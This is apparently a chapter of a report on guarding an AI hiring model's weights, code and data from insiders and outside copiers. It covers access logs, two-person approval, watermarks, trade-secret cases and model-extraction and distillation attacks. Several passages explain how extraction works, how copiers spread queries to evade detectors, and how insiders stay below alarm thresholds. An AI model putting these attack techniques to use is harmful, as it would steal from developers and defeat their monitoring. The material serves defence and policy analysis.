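Software has to pick out the suspicious entries in the access log, and even good software sometimes flags harmless ones. If 2,000 staff each open 50 protected files a day, the log grows by 100,000 entries daily. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless entries would produce about 100 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take almost 17 hours, or about two people's full working day.

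Real thefts are also rare. Suppose one entry in a million belongs to a theft and the alarm catches 90% of those. In ten working days the company records a million entries, which trigger about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. An investigator who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

The burden depends heavily on what the firm chooses to monitor. The table uses a 0.1% error rate throughout, which is only an illustration for Google.

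| What the alarm watches | Entries a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| All protected files, 2,000 staff | 100,000 | 100 |
| All protected files at the CV firm, 40 engineers | 2,000 | 2 |
| Uploads and downloads at Google | 6,000,000 | 6,000 |
| The CV firm's complete weights, 4 people opening them twice | 8 | Practically none |

For the last row, a manager can quickly read all eight entries and ask about any that look odd, without using statistics. This ease of review is the best argument for keeping access records at a small firm.

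A larger company can make its alarms more useful by combining log entries. Ding converted and uploaded 129 files on the first day. One PDF sent to a personal account may be a payslip, but 129 in a day warrant an inquiry whatever they contain. However, a thief who knows the threshold can stay below it. Ding's 1,000 files, spread evenly over the whole period, would have come to only about three a day.

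Decoys avoid much of this trade-off. The firm places a file labeled as something tempting, such as an old copy of the weights, where no one needs it for work, and raises an alarm whenever somebody opens it. A curious colleague or a backup program may still cause a false alarm, and the decoy won't catch a careful engineer who takes only the files she works with.

### Making copying harder

An alarm at best limits the damage after copying has begun. Other measures reduce how many people can copy the data or how much one person can take.

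*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, examines leaks by insiders and sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. The third level covers insiders and organised cybercriminals, and the top two cover state agencies. The report's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces through which staff use the model.

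The number of people matters more than it may seem. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. With forty such people, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%.

With four people who have access, the risk is about 2%. Nobody knows the true rate at which people leak, and it surely varies between people, but at any low rate a tenfold cut in access cuts the risk roughly tenfold. Most of the forty engineers don't need the weights file. They need to send the model CVs and look at its rankings, which they can do through a test service that doesn't release the file. Engineers who change the model's internals need more access, so the firm will probably end up with a handful of people who can reach everything.

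For those few, the firm can require a second person to approve each export of the complete weights. The key server would release the data key only after both have signed the request, or the firm could split the key between them as in the schemes described earlier. A lone thief then needs an accomplice or, more likely, a colleague who approves without thinking. Ding's intern scanned his badge for him. She testified that she didn't know he was raising money in China, and that colleagues often scanned badges for each other. An approver should therefore not be a subordinate of the person asking. The firm also needs to keep requests rare, since someone who approves thirty a day will stop reading them.

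Two-person approval protects only the step it covers. If exports need approval but the weights sit readable on a training server that ten engineers can log in to, any of them can copy the weights without requesting an export. The firm also has to close that route, for instance by running training jobs on machines where staff can start and stop a job but cannot open the files.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights because the files are large. If the firm's network lets each person send out 100 MB a day, sending the 14 GB file takes 140 days. A thief can shrink the file to 3.5 GB, and the transfer to 35 days, by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually reduces a language model's quality only slightly. Using several accounts would be faster still, but a month of transfers at the maximum rate is much easier to notice than a two-minute copy.

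Documents are far too small for such a limit to catch. At about 3 KB a page, 14,000 pages of plain text come to 42 MB, less than half of one day's allowance. Ding's screenshots would have taken up more, but the CV firm's technical file would easily fit within the limit.

For documents and code, the firm can instead move the work into a secured environment. Engineers connect to a remote desktop that shows them the files but blocks copying to their own laptops, has no general internet access, and releases results only after a check. This would have blocked Ding's route through the Notes application, but he could still have photographed the screen. At ten seconds a page, photographing 14,000 pages takes 39 hours, which would discourage some thieves, but the hundred most important pages take under 20 minutes.

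Large AI developers have adopted some of these controls for their model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models and had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold them. But the security standard it was meeting at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders, so even a company with far more money than the CV firm was unwilling to promise protection against a skilled employee with standing access.

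Every control also slows honest work, and engineers on a deadline look for ways around it, such as keeping a local copy. For the CV firm, I expect tight limits on the weights and the applicants' data to be worth the trouble, with lighter rules for the source code, which everyone edits daily. AI agents that use an employee's credentials need the same limits, since they can open whatever that employee can and go through files much faster.

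### Auditors, authorities and customers

The firm cannot run any of these controls on somebody else's computer. In January 2024 a language model called "Miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, and Mensch said the copy was watermarked. The customer had received it lawfully, so neither encryption nor an access record at Mistral would have prevented the leak.

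Contracts offer only limited protection in such a case. Mistral could have claimed damages from its customer, but anyone who had downloaded the file could keep running it. The harm was modest because the model was old, so companies that have to hand over copies could limit their risk by sending an older or smaller version if it serves the recipient's purpose.

The CV firm's customers never receive the model, and the firm only has to keep it that way. Its auditor is a harder case because she may ask for the weights, the training data and the technical file. But an audit seldom requires her to keep copies, since her job is to run tests, read documents and draw conclusions. The firm can offer her a review room, where she works on a computer without an internet connection and leaves with notes that both sides have checked. American courts commonly order something similar in patent disputes, so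 that the opposing side's experts can read source code without taking it away. Remote access to a secured environment costs less and works the same way, except that nobody can see whether she is photographing her screen.

If the firm runs the room, it can watch which files the auditor examines and could show her a cleaner version of the system than the one its customers use. Hashes can help her detect a substitution. The ranking service can publish a hash of the weights it has loaded, signed by a protected machine as described earlier, and she can compare it with the hash of the weights in the room. For the training data, she has to rely on hashes recorded when the model was trained. A neutral company could run the room instead, but the firm would then have to trust that company.

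The firm can hardly insist that officials from a national authority visit its office. But the AI Act provides for remote access to training data where appropriate, so the firm can prepare a secured environment in advance and propose that officials use it. If the authority wants its own copy, the firm can send only the parts that the request covers and must otherwise rely on the confidentiality duty in Article 78.

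### Tracing a leaked copy

If several people have received the same file, the firm cannot tell from a leaked copy which of them leaked it. To make leaks traceable, it can give each recipient a slightly different version. In a document, it can pick ten sentences and write each in two ways, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough for all the engineers, auditors and officials. Copying and pasting preserves the wording, so such a mark would have survived Ding's copying of text through the Notes application. Summarising the text, or having an AI system rephrase it, would remove most of the mark.

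Weights can carry a mark too. A common method reads each bit of the mark from a secret combination of many weights. Take four weights,

0.31, −0.12, 0.25 and 0.08,

and the secret pattern +, +, −, −. Adding the first two and subtracting the others gives

0.31 − 0.12 − 0.25 − 0.08 = −0.14.

A negative result means 0. To write a 1 instead, the firm raises the first two weights by 0.05 and lowers the other two by 0.05, and the sum becomes

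0.36 − 0.07 − 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.06.

In a real model, the firm spreads each bit over thousands of weights, so each weight changes very little and the rankings stay almost the same. A 32-bit mark has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an unrelated model would have a one in 4.3 billion chance of showing the auditor's exact mark.

Further training and compression weaken the mark but may not erase it. Two recipients can do more damage by averaging their copies, which moves the bits on which their marks differ towards zero and makes them unreadable. Longer codes can still identify at least one member of a small group, but the firm has to decide in advance how large a group to plan for.

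Reading this kind of mark requires the leaked weights. If a rival runs the stolen model behind its own website, the firm can only send it CVs and look at the answers. Developers prepare for this by training a model to give an unusual response to a secret input. For a CV-ranking model, that input should be something nobody would put in a CV, such as a long nonsense string, because a trigger that real applicants might hit by chance would distort hiring decisions.

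The firm makes every marked copy, so an accused auditor can reply that the firm itself leaked her version. The firm has a stronger case if she signed the hash of her copy on receipt and the firm then deleted its own, but it would have to prove the deletion. Cryptographers have designed protocols in which only the recipient sees the finished copy. These protocols are complicated, and a neutral party that marks and delivers the files is probably easier to arrange.

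Traceable ABE tries to trace leaked keys rather than leaked files. The authority builds a number linked to the person into her private key so that she can't remove it without breaking the key. Le and colleagues described untraceable keys, which show that ordinary ABE doesn't guarantee this. Tracing keys also helps only if insiders leak keys. An engineer can instead decrypt the weights and leak those without sharing her key.

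All these methods identify a copy or an account, but its holder may be innocent. For example, somebody may have broken into the auditor's computer. The firm can use the mark to decide where to start its inquiries.

### Did the owner take reasonable steps?

A firm that wants a court to act against the thief generally has to show that the information was a trade secret. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps under the circumstances to keep it secret. US law also requires reasonable measures to protect secrecy.

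Ding's lawyers attacked this point. They noted that 160,000 people could open many of the documents, and they criticized what they called an incoherent system of confidentiality labels. The jury convicted him anyway. Juries give no reasons, so the verdict doesn't show how much weight each of Google's measures carried, but it does show that protections can be reasonable and still fail. Most of the measures listed in the indictment were ordinary, such as guards, badges, logins, training, signed agreements and restricted access, and the list included neither ABE nor a tamper-evident log.

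Either technology would help the CV firm show that it took secrecy seriously, but a list of named people who may open the weights would help nearly as much. Careless practice could hurt the firm even if the system is strong. If the firm encrypts the technical file under a strict rule and then emails a readable copy to the sales team, the defence will ask about the email. The firm also has to say exactly what the secret is. An access record that identifies files by their hashes helps by tying the stolen copy to a particular version.

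Unlike the thief, a rival that acquires or uses a leaked secret acts unlawfully under the Directive only if it knew, or ought to have known, that somebody had disclosed it unlawfully. A firm that discovers a leak should therefore write quickly to the engineer's new employer, which can hardly claim ignorance about anything it does with the material after reading the letter.

### Proving that a rival used the secret

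Evidence against an engineer does not automatically count against the company that hired them. Elon Musk's company xAI learned this when it sued its competitor OpenAI in September 2025, after several xAI employees had moved there in quick succession. According to Courthouse News, an engineer named Xuechen Li had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. OpenAI had offered him a job but later withdrew the offer. Li has denied wrongdoing, and OpenAI says that he never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

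Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts indicating that OpenAI induced the theft, or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. She wrote, "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation". xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin refused because xAI should have investigated sufficiently before suing.

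The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted xAI's methods for training Grok 4. Lin considered it routine to ask candidates about earlier work and was concerned that a different ruling would expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). On 15 June she dismissed the suit permanently, considering it futile to continue (Stempel, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

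No court examined OpenAI's systems, so the ruling does not establish what they contained. It does show the limit of a company's own records, since even perfect logs at xAI, which could have proved every upload Li made, would have contained nothing about OpenAI's conduct.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the stolen material. According to an analysis on Mondaq, this is exceptionally hard with AI because even the developers of large models cannot fully explain how a particular input shaped a particular ability. Unlike a stolen customer list, whose use becomes apparent when the rival starts calling the customers, a stolen training method may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

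The argument is strongest for methods and weaker for weights. Comparing two models' weights doesn't require understanding how the models work. A copy that someone has trained a little further stays recognisably close to the original, whereas two models trained separately from different random starting values have unrelated weights. Copied source code also leaves traces, such as identical mistakes, and the rival's own development records may show who added it and when. The CV firm's main obstacle would be getting a court to order the rival to open its files, because the firm must justify that order with evidence from outside the rival company.

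Earlier cases suggest what that evidence can look like. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of taking source code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor's cars also had their radar in the same unusual place as WeRide's, where WeRide's code would need it. The court granted a preliminary injunction. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk's claim survived an early challenge because the rival's program had some of the same peculiar bugs as Autodesk's.

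A CV-ranking rival could be exposed in a similar way. Suppose the firm's model reads "Cambridge, MA" as a degree because of a parser fault, and the rival's new product makes the same mistake. One shared error might be coincidence or come from a common open-source tool, but a dozen in a product launched two months after the engineer changed jobs would give a court reason to inspect the product. The firm should keep a dated list of such quirks and anchor its hash, to show that the list existed before the rival's launch.

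### Blockchain records as evidence

Courts can accept electronic records without a blockchain, and Google's activity logs were part of the evidence against Ding. A blockchain can change who has to prove what if someone challenges a record.

Chinese courts have the clearest rules on blockchain evidence. In June 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted evidence stored on a blockchain in a copyright dispute, and that September the Supreme People's Court confirmed that internet courts could rely on blockchains, hashes and trusted time stamps to establish that electronic evidence is genuine. Under its rules for online litigation, in force since August 2021, a court may presume that data on a blockchain has not been altered since it was stored there if a technical check shows that the data is consistent. The other side can try to rebut this presumption, which does not cover the time before the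 data was stored. If a party gives good reasons to doubt that the data was true when it was stored, the court examines its source and how it was produced.

If a tamper-proof record shows that an engineer's account opened the model's weights on Friday evening and she denies doing it, she could not easily claim that somebody rewrote the record on Monday, but she could argue that a colleague had used her password.

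A 2024 amendment to eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, introduced a distinction between ordinary and "qualified" electronic ledgers. A court may not reject a ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or not qualified. But only records in a qualified ledger, which must be run by a supervised provider that meets set requirements, are legally presumed to be intact and in the correct order. An entry on a public blockchain such as Ethereum is therefore admissible, but the judge decides how much weight to give it, perhaps with the help of an expert.

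For the CV firm, a qualified time stamp on each hourly summary, alongside a witness, is the simpler way to get a presumption in EU courts. The firm would still need someone to explain to the judge how the entries got into the log.

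## Competitors who copy the system from outside

Ding copied files that he was allowed to open. A competitor can instead subscribe to the CV firm's service, send in CVs and use the rankings that come back to rebuild the model, or one like it. This is called model extraction. If the competitor trains a new model on the rankings, the technique is distillation, which developers also use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

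*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes extraction from direct theft. An extractor can copy a system without its weights, design or training data if the service accepts repeated queries and gives answers specific enough to learn from. The copy is a different model that gives similar answers, whereas someone who steals the 14 GB weights file has the firm's own model.

Encryption and access records do not help against this kind of copying, because the competitor never asks for a key and every query in the operating logs is a valid request from a paying customer. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), a suspicious pattern in such attacks may emerge only over many queries. A tamper-evident log could still help the firm if it sued a customer for breach of contract and had to prove how many CVs that customer had submitted.

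### Eleven queries for eleven unknowns

Take a much simpler system than the firm's, one that scores applicants or borrowers on ten inputs:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀.

Each x is an input, such as years of experience, or 1 for a degree and 0 for none. The owner keeps the ten weights and the starting value b secret, which makes eleven unknowns. Every exact score gives the competitor one equation, so eleven well-chosen queries are enough to find them all.

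| Query | What the competitor submits | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All inputs at 0 | 12.3 | b = 12.3 |
| 2 | One year of experience, the rest at 0 | 15.1 | 2.8 points per year |
| 3 | A degree, the rest at 0 | 20.3 | 8.0 points for a degree |
| 4 to 11 | Each of the other eight inputs at 1 in turn | … | The other eight weights |

If the service rejects an empty application, the competitor can submit eleven sufficiently different ones instead, but then has to solve the resulting equations together. Many credit models convert the sum into a probability p with a fixed formula, the logistic function. The competitor can undo that step by computing ln(p / (1 − p)) and still needs only eleven queries.

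In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether they could copy logistic models trained on public datasets by querying them. They recovered every model with two possible outcomes, using one more query than the model had inputs. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

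Rounding the scores gives the owner limited protection. With whole-number scores, queries 1 and 2 return 12 and 15, and the competitor estimates 3 points per year of experience instead of 2.8. But if it submits fifty years instead of one, the service returns 152, and the estimate becomes (152 − 12) / 50 = 2.8. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on models with several outcomes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that saw only the final decisions.

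If the service returns only a ranking, the competitor can never learn b or the overall scale of the weights, because adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the order unchanged. To copy the ranking, it needs only the nine ratios between the weights, and it can find each by comparing CVs. For example, it can compare a graduate with no experience to non-graduates with different amounts of it. The non-graduate overtakes the graduate between 34 and 35 months, so a degree is worth a little under three years of experience. If the possible range is fifty years, halving it repeatedly finds the right month in ten comparisons. All nine ratios take about ninety comparisons, and a service that ranks hundreds of CVs at once makes many of them in a single submission.

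In the 2016 experiments, attackers who saw only yes-or-no answers needed about 2,050 queries on average to recover a linear model, fifty times as many as when they saw probabilities. With 827 queries, they could train a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs.

### From solving to imitating

Tramèr and colleagues also copied a decision tree, which sends each applicant through a series of questions to one of several end points. The service returned a confidence value with each decision. Because this value usually differed between end points, it showed which path an applicant had taken. The researchers changed one input at a time, watched for the value to change, and so found where each question drew its line. They recovered a tree with 26 end points, trained on German credit data, exactly. It took 1,150 queries and less than eleven minutes. (They attacked only models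 in their own accounts.)

Solving for a model's parameters becomes impractical as models grow. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, five for each parameter, before the copy matched its outputs on more than 99.9% of inputs. At that ratio, the CV firm's model, with 7 billion parameters, would take 35 billion queries, or about 110 years at a tenth of a second each. The solution would not be unique either, because many different sets of parameters produce the same outputs. A competitor therefore imitates a large model instead, by collecting several thousand CVs with the firm's rankings and training its own model to give the same answers.

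A copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often it is right, or by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, warns that a copy can have high accuracy and low fidelity. Two models that each judge 80% of applicants correctly can disagree on as many as 40%. A rival that wants a product to sell needs accuracy, while applicants who want to know which phrases raise their score in the firm's system need fidelity.

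*Cutpurse* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent experiment, copied five kinds of model for tabular data, using six public datasets. The attacker had a small sample of similar data, saw the models' probabilities, knew what kind of model to train and could make at most 1,000 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on 80% of new cases on average, ranging from about 50% to 98%. On census data, where the models predict whether someone has a high income, agreement was between 71% and 90%. The lower end of that range is poor, because about three-quarters of the people in that dataset have the lower income, so a copy that always answered "lower" would agree most of the time. The paper doesn't price the queries, but at the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, 1,000 would cost ten cents.

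Services that explain their decisions may reveal more to an attacker. Magara and colleagues found that knowing which inputs mattered most to a decision gave the attacker no overall advantage. LIME, a common explanation tool, also reports value ranges for each input, and these raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But the ranges came from the distribution of the data, so the attacker could calculate similar ones from a few examples. On one model, withholding the ranges cut an earlier attack's agreement from 80% to 40%, but the new attack reached 92% without any explanations.

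An explanation of what would have changed the decision reveals much more. If the smallest change that turns a refusal into an acceptance adds three units of income and one unit of savings, income weighs three times as much as savings in a linear model. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single decision with a version of this explanation can be enough to recover a linear model's entire dividing line. With some other ways of measuring the smallest change, recovering a model with ten inputs takes eleven decisions with explanations. The proofs assume that inputs can take any value, which is not true of inputs such as a university degree.

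EU law encourages such explanations. In a February 2025 case about a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a company could tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The right to an explanation covers only decisions about the person asking, so a rival could not easily collect thousands of explanations this way. The risk is greater if the company attaches an explanation to every answer its customers receive.

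### Distillation on an industrial scale

The largest known copying campaigns target general-purpose language models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
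| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which may not look unusual. Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and request metadata. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other developers reported campaigns in the same month. According to Lawfare, Google described one with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Mahmood testified that OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to Congress.

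In September the US government took up the accusation when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

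According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain the mismatch.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the US accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, notes that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American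 models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies and the developers acknowledge that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is mainly about false accounts, breach of terms and scale. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the campaigns contributed, because the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned from them. Smaller collections can also be useful. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

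A rival copying the CV firm's system would need far fewer answers than a company trying to match Claude, because ranking CVs is one narrow task. If the firm charges €0.50 per CV, the rival could have 20,000 CVs scored for €10,000, which is probably much cheaper than collecting recruiters' judgments for years. The same reasoning applies to credit scoring. But each score carries much less information than a page of Claude's reasoning. The rival would also need realistic CVs to submit, and its copy would reproduce the original system's mistakes.

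The firm has two advantages over Anthropic. It sells to companies that sign contracts, so nobody can easily open 24,000 accounts with it. A rival that sells the copy in the EU must write its own technical documentation that states where its training data came from and how it was labelled. The rival would have to disclose the copying or give the authorities false documentation.

### What rivals may learn lawfully

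The AI Act requires the firm to disclose some information about the system that competitors can obtain. Under Article 13, the firm must give customers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in a public EU database, where an entry includes the instructions for use and a short description of the inputs and how the system works. Entries for policing and migration systems are not public. The firm should therefore write its instructions assuming that competitors will read them, and keep the detailed design in the technical file.

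The Trade Secrets Directive also protects independent discovery. A rival that pays its own recruiters to rate CVs may end up with a nearly identical system and owe the firm nothing. Hiring the firm's staff is lawful too, as long as they do not bring its secrets with them.

The Directive also permits reverse engineering. Anyone may observe, study, take apart or test a product that is available to the public, or one that they lawfully possess and have no legal duty to leave unexamined. It is unclear how far this covers a model that customers can query but never possess. The preamble allows contracts to restrict reverse engineering, so the firm's terms should forbid customers to train a competing model on its answers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms broadly do. The firm could then sue a customer that did so for breach of contract, but it would be harder to sue a company that never signed the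 terms and obtained the answers from somebody else.

### Defences at the query interface

**Rate limits** cap how many queries a customer can make. No practical limit protects a linear model that eleven queries can recover. With a limit of 1,000 CVs a day, a copier would need twenty days to submit 20,000, but a large employer may legitimately receive more than 1,000 applications in a day. The firm could tie the limit to the number of vacancies a customer has advertised, so a copier would have to invent vacancies to raise it.

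**Identity checks** make it harder to spread queries over many accounts, and they matter most for services that anyone can join online. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers had exploited most. One network that resold access to its models had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The CV firm can check a new customer's company registration and website in a few minutes, though a rival may still buy through a friendly company.

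**Less detailed answers** raise the number of queries a copier needs, fiftyfold in the 2016 experiments, but they also give honest customers less information. A recruiter who sees only a ranking cannot tell whether the fourth and fifth applicants are nearly tied or far apart, which matters if only four get an interview. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for customers to interpret the output, which limits how much the firm can hide.

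The US agencies also recommend altering the answers given to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), developers can vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning or quietly send suspects to a weaker model. This would be a bad idea in hiring or credit, because a firm that mistook an honest customer for a copier would knowingly rank real applicants less accurately, and neither the applicants nor the recruiter would know.

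**Detection of query patterns** is the most ambitious defence. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how well it works when only the questions connect the accounts. Khilar designed a detector using about a million real messages to a chatbot, then tested it once on 17 later weeks. Simulated copiers spread their questions over 50 accounts, each as active as an ordinary user.

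When the copiers used ready-made collections of questions, the detectors caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Methods that judged each account separately had caught almost none in the earlier weeks. When the copiers mixed in ordinary questions, the best detector still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks. The copy also learned less from campaigns that escaped every detector, at most 42% of what it learned from an easily detected campaign.

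These tests favoured the defender, because copiers made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When copiers made up 2.5% or less, no detector caught them reliably while keeping false alarms rare. Campaigns that pass on real users' questions may be undetectable from the questions alone. *Caliber* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about heavy users, whose query volumes and topics overlap with those of copiers.

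Traps have produced fewer false alarms so far, but the evidence is weaker. *Let Them Steal* (2026) gives each session a suspicion score and springs the trap when the score exceeds 0.6. None of 500 simulated honest sessions triggered it. But one in twenty sessions from the most demanding type of honest user scored 0.57 or more, which leaves little margin if real users behave differently from simulated ones.

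Detectors also tend to flag people who test a system carefully. In Khilar's experiments, honest groups that ran a standard maths test from 3 or 10 accounts triggered the detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as copiers did. The CV firm would have the same problem with bias checks. A customer checking whether the system disadvantages women submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name, and a copier also changes one input at a time. The firm should ask the customer what the queries are for before it blocks such an account. It could also offer a separate test account with higher limits to customers who announce their checks in advance.
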